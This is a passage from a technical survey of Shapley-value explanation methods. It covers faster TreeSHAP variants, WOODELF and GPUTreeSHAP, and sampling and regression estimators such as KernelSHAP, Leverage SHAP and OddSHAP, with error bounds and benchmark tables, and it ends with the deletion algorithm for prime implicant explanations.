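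By 2019, Lundberg and colleagues wrote the value function as approximately equal to the conditional expectation and noted that they define it "using tree traversal". The SHAP library's documentation now lists the two versions as separate options, "tree_path_dependent" and "interventional". A background dataset is optional for the first, because it can use the training counts stored in the tree instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses the older description, calling the path-dependent value an empirical conditional expectation along the tree's splits.

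Nadel and Wettenstein consider the interventional version more accurate because path-dependent counts are biased when features are correlated. But they measure accuracy against the interventional expectation, so they won't persuade someone who wants conditional values.

### Faster path-dependent algorithms

Several later algorithms compute the same path-dependent scores in less time. The first version of Yang's Fast TreeSHAP is faster than TreeSHAP by a constant factor. The second version does part of the computation once per tree in advance, which reduces the time for $n$ instances to $O(nTLD + TL2^DD)$. Linear TreeSHAP, published by Yu and colleagues in 2022, takes $O(LD)$ time per tree and has no exponential term.

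Linear TreeSHAP's speed advantage over TreeSHAP matters most for deep trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compares the two on a CPU, using models for five text-classification datasets. Each model has 100 or 300 trees, with depths of up to 100 and a total of 24,000 to 181,000 leaves. TreeSHAP took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per instance and Linear TreeSHAP took 7 to 87, making Linear TreeSHAP about 4 to 20 times faster.

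Fast methods can also lose precision to rounding. According to *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), the first version of Linear TreeSHAP was less numerically stable than its replacement. The efficiency property determines what the scores should sum to, so checking their sum is a simple test. *QuadraSHAP* classes an implementation as broken if the sum is off by more than 0.0001.

Newer algorithms use numerical integration, or quadrature. The Shapley weights can be written as integrals:

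$$\frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!} = \int_0^1 t^k (1-t)^{d-1-k}\, dt$$

The weighted sum of coefficients for a leaf therefore equals

$$\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} \big((1-t)\,z_j + t\,o_j\big)\, dt.$$

For income at the leaf with value 12, the integrand is ⅔(1 − $t$) + $t$ and the integral is 5/6, the same as ½ × (⅔ + 1) in the worked example. A weighted average of the integrand at a few values of $t$ can replace the table of coalition sizes. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) uses this method, called quadrature, to remove the dependence on depth, and the shapiq library has adopted the algorithm for its path-dependent mode.

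GPUTreeSHAP, by Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, speeds up the computation by running it on graphics processors (GPUs). It handles each root-to-leaf path separately and packs the paths together so that few GPU threads are idle.

### Large background datasets

The original interventional SHAP method compares every instance with every background row, so explaining $n$ instances with $m$ background rows takes time proportional to $nm$. PLTreeSHAP (Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) and WOODELF (Nadel and Wettenstein) both reduce this to $n + m$.

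WOODELF uses the fact that a background row affects a leaf's contribution only through which tests it passes on the path to that leaf. A path with $D$ tests has at most $2^D$ patterns of passes and failures, however many rows there are. The algorithm counts the rows with each pattern in one pass over the background data. It then computes how much the leaf would add to each feature's score for every pattern an instance might have. Explaining an instance then only requires finding its pattern at each leaf and looking up the results.

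There are $4^D$ pairs of patterns, but the fourth rule eliminates any pair in which the instance and the row fail the same test, which leaves $3^D$. The total time is

$$O(mTL + nTLD + TL3^DD).$$

PLTreeSHAP also has a factor of $3^D$, but there it multiplies the number of instances.

Nadel and Wettenstein timed the algorithms on two datasets, with 100 trees of depth 6 in each model. For the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset, they explained 472,432 rows using 118,108 background rows and 397 features. For the KDD Cup 1999 network intrusion dataset, they explained 2,984,154 rows using 4,898,431 background rows and 127 features. They ran everything on Google Colab, with no parallel processing on the CPU and an A100 for the GPU times. Asterisks mark estimates.

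| Method | Hardware | Fraud, path-dependent | Fraud, interventional | Intrusion, path-dependent | Intrusion, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP library | CPU | 151 s | 10 days* | 51 min | 8 years* |
| Fast TreeSHAP, second version | CPU | 16 s | – | 373 s | – |
| PLTreeSHAP | CPU | – | 245 s | – | 44 min |
| GPUTreeSHAP | GPU | 0.9 s | 14 hours* | 7.9 s | 3 months* |
| WOODELF | CPU | 6 s | 12 s | 96 s | 162 s |
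| WOODELF | GPU | 3.3 s | 10 s | 3.3 s | 16 s |

The eight-year figure is extrapolated from a run with 100 background rows, the most that the SHAP library accepts. That run took about 90 minutes, which is how long a user of the library would actually wait. This is still about 33 times as long as WOODELF took on a CPU with all 4.9 million rows. The comparison with the other two CPU methods is less exact because they don't support XGBoost, the library used for the main models. Nadel and Wettenstein instead ran them on LightGBM and scikit-learn models with the same number of trees and maximum depth.

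The factor of $3^D$ grows from 729 at depth 6 to about 3.5 billion at depth 20. Nadel and Wettenstein acknowledge that PLTreeSHAP and the SHAP library may be faster for very deep trees or small datasets. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) adapts the approach to deep trees, and *Woodelf++* (2026) extends it to partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature.

### Sums, labels and probabilities

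All of these algorithms handle an ensemble one tree at a time. The value function of a sum of trees is the sum of their value functions, so each feature's Shapley value for the ensemble is the sum of its Shapley values for the trees. Computing it for 100 trees therefore takes 100 times as long as for one. The same applies to averages, including forests that average their trees' class probabilities.

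We can use the same algorithm to explain a single tree's score, label or probability by changing the value in each leaf. In an ensemble, a final label or probability depends on the combination of leaves the input reaches, so the individual trees no longer contribute separately. We could merge the trees into one, but 100 trees with 64 leaves each might need up to $64^{100}$ leaves. Computing Shapley values for labels decided by a vote is #P-hard even with independent features.

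Nadel and Wettenstein describe the same contrast in terms of logic. If a function is a weighted sum of ANDs, computing its Shapley values takes linear time, because each AND contributes separately. If the function is instead an OR of the same ANDs, computing the Shapley values is #P-hard.

The same difficulty arises when the explained output is a probability. A boosted classifier typically sums the outputs of its trees to get the log-odds, then applies the logistic function $\sigma$. Logistic regression on binary features is a special case, since each term $w_ix_i$ is a tree with one split and leaf values of 0 and $w_i$. The hardness proof for logistic regression by Van den Broeck and colleagues therefore applies to the predicted probabilities of boosted trees, even when no tree has more than one split.

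Lundberg and colleagues use an approximation when the output is a probability or a loss. For each background row, they compute the scores for the sum of the trees and rescale them to add up to the change in the transformed output. For example, suppose the background row has log-odds of −2, a high income adds 1, and owning a home adds 3. The probability rises from 0.119 to 0.881. Rescaling the scores of 1 and 3 gives 0.190 for income and 0.571 for home ownership, whereas the exact Shapley values are 0.150 and 0.612. Both pairs have the right sum, so checking the efficiency property would not reveal the error.

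## Estimating Shapley values by sampling and regression

TreeSHAP cannot compute exact Shapley values for the predicted probability of a boosted classifier, and no known exact method is fast enough for a large neural network. Sampling methods can estimate Shapley values for any model because they need only its outputs. These estimates don't contradict the #P-hardness results, which concern exact values. The methods differ in how large their errors are for a given number of model evaluations, and in how much has been proved about those errors.

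### Permutation sampling

Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada proposed permutation sampling in 2009. It averages over a random selection of orders instead of all $n!$:

1. Draw an order of the features at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Start from the empty coalition, add the features one at a time in that order, and compute the value of the coalition after each step.
3. Credit each feature with the change in value when it joined.
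4. Repeat this for $m$ orders and average each feature's credits.

Each new order gives a credit for every feature and requires only $n-1$ new coalition values, because the empty and full coalitions have the same values in every order. The estimates are unbiased because a Shapley value is by definition the average credit over all orders.

For the accepted conference paper, suppose we draw only the two orders worked through earlier, one starting with guidelines and the other with framework. Averaging their credits gives 0.41 for guidelines, −0.19 for theory, 0.16 for framework and 0.31 for applications, while the exact scores are 0.36, −0.14, 0.23 and 0.23. The credits sum to 11/16 in every order, so the estimates do too, and we cannot judge the sampling error by checking their sum.

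Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of orders that is always enough. If a feature's credits lie in an interval of width $r$, the average $\hat\phi_i$ over $m$ independent orders satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\Big).$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the sample size that *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) derives:

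$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the model's output is between 0 and 1, every credit is between −1 and 1, so $r = 2$. For an error of at most 0.01 with a failure probability of 0.05, we need $2 \times \ln 40 / 0.0001$, or about 74,000 orders.

That number covers one feature. To cover all $n$ features, we can allow each a failure probability of $\delta/n$, so that the total is at most $\delta$. The logarithm becomes $\ln(2n/\delta)$, and for 100 features the number of orders rises to about 166,000. Those orders require about 16.4 million coalition values, a tiny fraction of the $2^{100}$ coalitions. The number of orders grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

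The guarantee bounds the additive error. In general, no efficient method can guarantee a small relative error for every score, because it would have to decide which scores are exactly zero.

### Fewer orders for the same error

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a feature's credits are all either −1 or 1. The credits for guidelines in the conference example are between 1/8 and 1/2, with a variance of about 0.014. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, gives about 1,500 orders instead of 74,000. The normal approximation from the central limit theorem gives about 530.

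In practice, we have to estimate the variance from the same sample, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose a feature changes the prediction from 0 to 1 in 2% of orders and has no effect in the rest, so its score is 0.02. There is a 13% chance that the feature has no effect in any of the first 100 sampled orders. In that case, the estimated variance and the width of the confidence interval are both 0.

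Stratified sampling can also reduce the variance. It groups a feature's possible contributions by the size of the coalition the feature joins and samples each group separately. The 2022 paper proves that, with the optimal number of samples for each size, the variance is never higher than with permutation sampling. According to *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), Castro and colleagues later developed a method for choosing these numbers. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) gives an error bound for stratified sampling that is tighter than Hoeffding's once the number of samples exceeds $(n+1)^2/4$, which is about 2,550 for 100 features.

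Antithetic sampling pairs each order with its reverse. A feature that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so an unusually high credit in one is often offset by an unusually low credit in the other. If features interact only in pairs, averaging the credits from a single order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. Every other feature $j$ comes before $i$ in exactly one of the two orders, so $i$ receives half of the interaction between $i$ and $j$ on average, as the Shapley formula requires.

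For guidelines, the variances work out as follows. The last column uses the normal approximation for an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence.

| Sampling method | Variance per sampled contribution | Contributions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 0.0138 | 528 |
| Stratified, with equal numbers for each size | 0.0069 | 267 |
| Stratified, with all samples at sizes 1 and 2 | 0.0035 | 133 |
| Random orders paired with their reverses | 0.0044 | 169 |

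Sizes 0 and 3 need no sampling because each has only one coalition. Stratified sampling has a disadvantage that the table does not show. Each sampled contribution requires two coalition values and usually helps estimate only one feature's score, whereas a sampled order gives a contribution for every feature.

Quasi-random methods choose orders that are spread more evenly than random ones. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) uses kernel herding, which measures the similarity between orders and repeatedly adds one that is unlike those already chosen. With $m$ orders, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$ under certain conditions, though choosing the orders takes time proportional to $m^2$. According to *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024), the 2021 paper also represents orders as points on a sphere and samples from the sphere.

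### Errors in the coalition values

So far, we have assumed that we can compute coalition values exactly. For interventional SHAP, each value is an average over a data distribution, and we usually estimate it from background rows. If each coalition value is wrong by at most $\eta$, each credit is wrong by at most $2\eta$, and sampling more orders doesn't reduce this error. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026), which assigns Shapley values to datasets instead of features, bounds the total error by Hoeffding's term for the sampling plus a fixed term for the approximate coalition values.

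Hoeffding's inequality also bounds the error from using a small background sample, because an interventional score is the average, over the background rows, of baseline scores between −1 and 1. If we compute the baseline scores for 100 random rows exactly, the inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.27 with 95% confidence. The actual error is usually smaller, since baseline scores rarely vary across the whole range.

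Drawing a new background row for each order avoids the fixed error. The credit from a random order and a random row is an unbiased estimate of the score for the whole distribution, and it still lies between −1 and 1. About 74,000 orders are therefore enough for one feature, with one model evaluation for each coalition value. The same approach works for conditional SHAP only if we can sample from the conditional distributions. If we have to estimate those distributions from data, drawing more orders doesn't remove the error in the estimate.

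### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP also introduced KernelSHAP, which replaces the average over orders with a regression. It approximates the value function with an additive model

$$u(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i,$$

and chooses the coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_{0 < |S| < n} \mu(S)\,\big(u(S) - v(S)\big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

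subject to $u(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$ and $u(N) = v(N)$. The formula for the weight $\mu$ is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the method treats these two as constraints. Abraham Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the optimal coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_n$ are exactly the Shapley values.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a short proof. Solving the regression yields

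$$\beta_i = \frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{n} + \sum_{0<|S|<n} \frac{n\,[i \in S] - |S|}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\,\big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)\big),$$

where $[i \in S]$ is 1 if $i$ belongs to $S$ and 0 otherwise. If $S$ contains $i$, the fraction simplifies to $1/\big(n\binom{n-1}{|S|-1}\big)$. If it doesn't, the fraction simplifies to $-1/\big(n\binom{n-1}{|S|}\big)$. These are the weights of $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula.

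The additive model's coefficients are the Shapley values even when the model fits poorly. In the conference example, it predicts 58/64 for the coalition of guidelines and framework, whose actual value is 48/64.

The full regression includes all $2^n - 2$ coalitions between the empty and the full one. KernelSHAP samples some of them, with probabilities proportional to $\mu$, and fits the additive model to the sample. Every sampled coalition helps to estimate every score, but the result now depends on which coalitions are in the sample. In the conference example, some possible samples give these results:

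| Coalitions in the regression | Guidelines | Theory | Framework | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 23/64 | −9/64 | 15/64 | 15/64 |
| The 4 with one feature | 27/64 | −5/64 | 11/64 | 11/64 |
| The 4 with three features | 19/64 | −13/64 | 19/64 | 19/64 |
| The 8 with one or three features | 23/64 | −9/64 | 15/64 | 15/64 |

The constraints make every row sum to 11/16. When we combine the samples, the errors in the second and third rows cancel exactly. The combined sample pairs each coalition with its complement, and many later methods rely on this kind of pairing.

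*Shapley Values* (2025) notes that KernelSHAP is exact for an additive value function once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients. For other value functions, it shows that the estimates are asymptotically normal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the regression targets are values of whichever value function the user has chosen. With the default interventional values, therefore, more samples won't bring the estimates closer to conditional scores.

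### Bias, variance and paired coalitions

Covert and Lee examined how fast KernelSHAP converges in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020). The solution of the regression depends on a matrix $A$, which records how often pairs of features appear together, and a vector $b$, which combines the coalitions with their values. KernelSHAP estimates both from the sample and multiplies the inverse of the estimated $A$ by the estimated $b$. Both estimates are unbiased, but the result may not be, because the inverse of an average isn't generally the average of the inverses. Covert and Lee could prove only that KernelSHAP is consistent, meaning that it converges to the correct scores as the sample grows.

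They also constructed an unbiased version, which computes the matrix $A$ exactly and estimates only $b$. This is possible because $A$ depends only on the sampling probabilities. Its variance is proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is now the number of sampled coalitions.

The unbiased version turned out to be much less accurate. In 250 runs on a prediction from a census income dataset, variance accounted for nearly all the error of both versions, and the original had virtually no bias. Covert and Lee then compared how many samples each method needed to reach the same mean squared error, using 100 instances from each of four datasets. These are the numbers relative to the fastest method:

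| Method | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing each coalition with its complement made the original KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. For the unbiased version, Covert and Lee proved that pairing never increases the asymptotic variance of the quantities that go into $b$, but they needed an extra condition on the value function to prove the same for the scores.

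They also suggested stopping the sampling when the largest estimated standard deviation of any score is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. For the original KernelSHAP, this rule assumes that the variance falls as $1/m$, which they observed but did not prove.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works so well. Any value function splits into an odd part and an even part:

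$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N \setminus S)}{2}.$$

The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value. If feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$ in one order, then in the reverse order it joins the features that originally came after it, and the even part changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. These changes cancel when averaged over all orders. An ordinary regression has to fit both parts together, so the even part acts as noise in the scores. Pairing makes the regression fit the two parts separately, which removes this noise.

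Pairing can also account for interactions that an additive model leaves out. *PolySHAP* (2026) fits a polynomial instead, with terms for groups of features. It proves that paired KernelSHAP gives the same estimates as a paired polynomial fit with all two-feature terms. Fumagalli and colleagues prove more generally that, for any odd $k$, a paired fit with terms of up to $k$ features gives the same scores as one with terms of up to $k+1$.

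### Leverage SHAP

When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, nobody had proved a strong error bound for KernelSHAP with a finite number of samples. They changed KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities and proved such a bound for the modified method, Leverage SHAP.

In a regression, the leverage score of a data point measures how much it can influence the fit. Sampling points in proportion to their leverage scores is a standard way to solve a large regression approximately, but computing the scores usually requires going through all the points, which here means $2^n - 2$ coalitions. Musco and Witter proved that the leverage score of a coalition $S$ is simply

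$$\binom{n}{|S|}^{-1}.$$

All sizes therefore have the same total leverage, so we can sample by choosing a size between 1 and $n-1$ uniformly, and then a random coalition of that size. KernelSHAP samples very small and very large sizes more often. With 100 features, it samples a single-feature coalition about 9.8% of the time and a 50-feature coalition about 0.4% of the time, whereas Leverage SHAP samples each size about 1% of the time. Leverage SHAP also pairs coalitions with their complements and avoids sampling the same coalition twice.

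For an accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the expected number of coalition values is

$$m = O\!\Big(n \log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\Big).$$

The theorem guarantees that the estimated scores fit the value function almost as well as the true ones. Let $R$ be the weighted squared error of the full regression at the true Shapley values, using the weights $\mu(S)/(n-1)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimates have a squared error of at most $(1+\varepsilon)R$ in the same regression. This implies a bound on the scores themselves:

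$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\, n R \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\, \gamma\, \|\phi\|^2.$$

Here $\|\phi\|^2$ is the sum of the squared scores, and $\gamma$ is $R$ divided by the weighted sum of squares that the additive model explains beyond an equal split of the total among the features. If the value function is additive, $\gamma$ is 0 and the estimates are exact. For the conference classifier, $\gamma$ is 127/144, or about 0.88. Musco and Witter found median values of $\gamma$ of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.40 on three datasets with 8 to 12 features. In their experiments with artificial value functions, the errors of all the regression methods grew with $\gamma$, so the bound's dependence on $\gamma$ reflects a real difficulty.

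The bound is relative to the whole list of scores, so small scores can still have large relative errors. In the conference example, a total squared error of 10% of $\|\phi\|^2$ would be enough to change the sign of the score for theory. When all the true scores are equal, $\gamma$ is undefined, but the first bound still applies.

The theorem also requires many evaluations if we want a very small failure probability. The second term in $m$ is proportional to $1/\delta$, so reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies that term by ten. *Adalina* (2026) proves a bound on the absolute error in which the failure probability falls exponentially with the number of evaluations, as long as the target error is not too large. With this bound, the same reduction in $\delta$ requires only about 1.6 times as many evaluations.

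According to Musco and Witter, later work by Tyler Chen and colleagues (2025) gives a unified analysis of regression estimators that covers Leverage SHAP and provides finite-sample guarantees for KernelSHAP.

The experiments measure accuracy by the squared error as a fraction of $\|\phi\|^2$. Musco and Witter trained boosted models with 100 trees, so they could use TreeSHAP for the exact scores. These are the mean errors over 100 runs, with ten evaluations per feature:

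| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP, unpaired | KernelSHAP, SHAP library | Permutation sampling, SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.059 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0023 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.060 | 0.0104 | 0.0132 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0057 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0291 | 0.0139 |

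These are squared errors, so 0.0139 on the Communities dataset corresponds to an error of about 12% of the length of the score vector. Across all datasets and budgets where the methods weren't exact, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the library's KernelSHAP.

Most of Leverage SHAP's improvement over basic KernelSHAP comes from pairing. On the Communities dataset, Leverage SHAP without pairing had an error of 0.067, while KernelSHAP with pairing had an error of 0.026. Leverage SHAP also performed best when Musco and Witter added small or moderate random errors to the coalition values, like those that arise when we estimate the values from background data.

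### Reusing coalitions and correcting a fitted model

The Shapley value of a feature is the difference between two averages, one over coalitions that contain it and one over coalitions that don't. If we estimate these averages separately, every coalition contributes to one of the two averages for every feature. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) does this with a method called SVARM. A stratified version keeps separate averages for each coalition size and computes those for the smallest and largest sizes exactly. Its estimates are unbiased, and with $n$ features and $T$ evaluations their mean squared error is of order $\log n/(T - n\log n)$.

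Separate averages can be noisy because their variance depends on the coalition values themselves, which are often much larger than the differences between them. For example, adding 100 to every coalition value leaves all the contributions unchanged but can make an estimator that uses the values directly far noisier.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, reduce this variance by first fitting a simpler function $f$ to the sampled coalitions. Shapley values are additive across games, so

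$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f).$$

If $f$ is a linear model or a set of trees, we can compute its Shapley values exactly. We then need sampling only to estimate the Shapley values of $v - f$, whose values are small if $f$ fits $v$ well. Witter and colleagues call the method Regression MSR and its two main versions Linear MSR and Tree MSR. A poor fit makes the estimates noisier, but they still converge to the true Shapley values as the sample grows.

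To keep the estimates unbiased, the method splits the sample into $k$ parts. It fits $f$ on all but one part, uses the remaining part for the correction, and averages the results over the $k$ choices of held-out part. If it draws $m \ge k^2 n/(\varepsilon\delta)$ independent samples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the squared error of the scores is at most $\varepsilon$ times a weighted squared error of the worst of the $k$ fitted functions. Like the bound for Leverage SHAP, this one depends on how well a simpler function fits, but here the function need not be additive.

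The sample size in the theorem is much larger than the sizes that work in practice. With 100 features, $k = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is two million. Witter and colleagues also use $k = 10$ in their experiments, but the main comparison has only 40 evaluations per feature, or 4,000 for 100 features. The table gives mean relative squared errors, multiplied by 10,000:

| Method | Adult | Bike Sharing | Breast Cancer | NHANES | Communities | Mean of 8 datasets |
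|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 42.6 | 58.7 | 10.7 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 14.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 15.7 | 28.1 | 23.0 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 8.8 |
| Leverage SHAP | 5.4 | 19.1 | 9.7 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 4.6 |
| Linear MSR | 8.3 | 22.0 | 10.3 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 5.4 |
| Tree MSR | 0.17 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 0.0003 | 0.26 | 1.4 |

The models differ from those in Musco and Witter's experiments, so the errors in the two tables aren't comparable. Linear MSR performs about as well as Leverage SHAP because the two are nearly the same method. If we fit the linear model and estimate the correction on the same samples, the correction is zero, so the result is exactly Leverage SHAP.

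The comparison may favour Tree MSR on datasets with 30 or more features. Witter and colleagues needed exact scores to measure the errors, so on these datasets they explained random forests, which other tree models approximate well. This could account for the tiny error on NHANES. But on datasets with fewer than 30 features, they explained neural networks and computed the exact scores by enumeration. On Adult, which has 12 features, Leverage SHAP's error was still about 31 times that of Tree MSR.

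Tree MSR needs enough samples to fit the trees, and with small budgets it is less accurate than KernelSHAP. Witter and colleagues report that Proxy SPEX, which fits boosted trees but does not correct their scores, outperforms KernelSHAP when there are at most five evaluations per feature. The missing correction becomes a problem with larger budgets, because the fitted trees' scores need not converge to those of the value function.

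### Fitting only the odd part

Fumagalli and colleagues' method, OddSHAP, combines tree fitting with their result on odd and even parts. It expresses the value function in the Fourier basis, where terms with an odd number of features are odd functions and the rest are even. With 100 features, there are already 161,700 odd terms with three features each, so a regression can't include every odd term. OddSHAP instead fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions, uses the trees to identify the most important odd terms, and runs the regression with only those terms.

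Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators using about 100 evaluations per feature. The errors below are mean squared errors, which depend on the scale of each model's output, so they are comparable only within a column. DistilBERT is a language model and ViT16 is an image classifier.

| Method | DistilBERT, 14 features | ViT16, 16 features | Cancer, 30 features | NHANES, 79 features | Crime, 101 features |
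|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1,440 | 1,705 | 2,281 | 5,864 | 11,126 |
| SVARM | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻² | 15 |
| Permutation sampling | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 |
| Regression MSR | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 |

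OddSHAP had the best average rank across the eight datasets in the full comparison. Regression MSR was slightly more accurate on the language and image models, and FFD-RD, a method not in the table, had a lower error still on Cancer. SVARM has a proven finite-sample error bound, but its error was at least five times that of permutation sampling on the three larger datasets, so such a bound is a poor guide to which method will be most accurate on a given model.

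### Guarantees for the methods in common use

The proofs often cover a simpler algorithm than the one people run.

| Method | What is proved for a finite number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | An additive error for each feature, by Hoeffding's inequality |
| KernelSHAP | A bound for the method in Chen and colleagues' analysis, but not automatically for every option in the SHAP library |
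| Leverage SHAP | A bound relative to the regression error, but not for the released code as written |
| Regression MSR | A bound relative to the fit of $f$, if it splits the sample and draws independently with replacement |
| OddSHAP | Consistency only, so no error bound at a given budget |
| Proxy methods without a correction | Nothing in general, and their scores may not converge to the Shapley values |
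| Learned explainers such as FastSHAP | Nothing for an individual instance |

The SHAP library's KernelSHAP includes every coalition of a given size when the budget allows, and it can add a penalty that pushes small scores towards zero. With a fixed penalty, the solution to the regression is no longer the Shapley values. The released code for Leverage SHAP fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing it at random. Musco and Witter believe their guarantee still holds for this version but leave the proof to future work.

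Permutation sampling has the simplest guarantee, but that guarantee is weak for the number of evaluations people use. Ten evaluations per feature are enough to sample about ten feature orders, for which Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the error for a single feature is at most 0.86, on scores between −1 and 1. Measured errors are far smaller, but they come from particular models and datasets.

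Learned explainers avoid sampling when they explain a new instance. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, trains a neural network to output a score for every feature of an instance. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes these methods as fitting a function to true or estimated Shapley values by minimising a loss over training instances. Training takes many model evaluations, but each explanation afterwards needs only one pass through the network, so the approach suits explaining millions of predictions.

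A low average error on test instances doesn't bound the error on any single instance, especially one unlike the training data. We can check an individual explanation by running permutation sampling on the same instance, but a check with a guarantee takes as many evaluations as estimating the scores by permutation sampling alone.

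## Finding one prime implicant explanation

More samples bring an estimated Shapley value closer to the true one, but sampling can't establish a prime implicant explanation, because a set of features may preserve the prediction on a million random inputs and still fail on one that wasn't sampled. An exact method has to check whether a set forces the prediction on every input, then shrink the set until no feature can be removed. Shrinking takes only one check per feature for any model, so the difficulty of the problem depends on how hard each check is.

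### The deletion algorithm

Checking whether a set of features forces the prediction is in coNP for every classifier that we can evaluate in polynomial time, because a single counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't.

Ignatiev and colleagues use a simple procedure for the shrinking, known as the deletion algorithm:

1. Start with the set of all features, which always forces the prediction.
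2. Pick a feature that the algorithm has not yet examined, and check whether the set would still force the prediction without it.
3. If it would, remove the feature. Otherwise, keep it for good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn.

For the accepted conference paper with values 1, 0, 1, 1, this takes four checks:

| Feature examined | Set to check | Outcome of the check | Decision |
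|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | theory, framework, applications | The classifier rejects 0, 0, 1, 1 | Keep |
| Theory | guidelines, framework, applications | The classifier accepts every matching paper | Remove |
| Framework | guidelines, applications | The classifier rejects 1, 0, 0, 1 | Keep |
| Applications | guidelines, framework | The classifier rejects 1, 0, 1, 0 | Keep |

One pass is enough, because later removals can't make a feature we kept earlier redundant. Adding features to a set that forces the prediction gives another set that forces it, since every input that agrees with the instance on the larger set also agrees with it on the smaller one.

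Suppose the algorithm keeps feature $i$ because the current set $W$ doesn't force the prediction without it. The final set $R$ is contained in $W$, so $R$ without $i$ doesn't force the prediction either. So we can't remove any single feature from $R$. We can't remove several at once either, because removing more features from a set that doesn't force the prediction can't make it do so. With $n$ features, $n$ checks are enough.

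*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) therefore places the problem in FP^NP, the class of search problems solvable with polynomially many calls to a SAT oracle. The proof depends on the explanation guaranteeing the prediction in every case. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that if a set of features only has to preserve the prediction with high probability, adding a feature can break it, and that finding a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for a single decision tree.

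The order in which the algorithm examines the features can change its answer. Take the classifier

$x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$)

and the instance 1, 1, 1. If the algorithm examines $x_1$ first, it removes it, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ together force acceptance. It then has to keep both, and returns {$x_2$, $x_3$}. In the other four orders, it removes $x_2$ or $x_3$ first and ends with {$x_1$}. Any prime implicant explanation is the answer for some order, since we can examine all the features outside it first. But nothing in the algorithm favours a short explanation over a long one.

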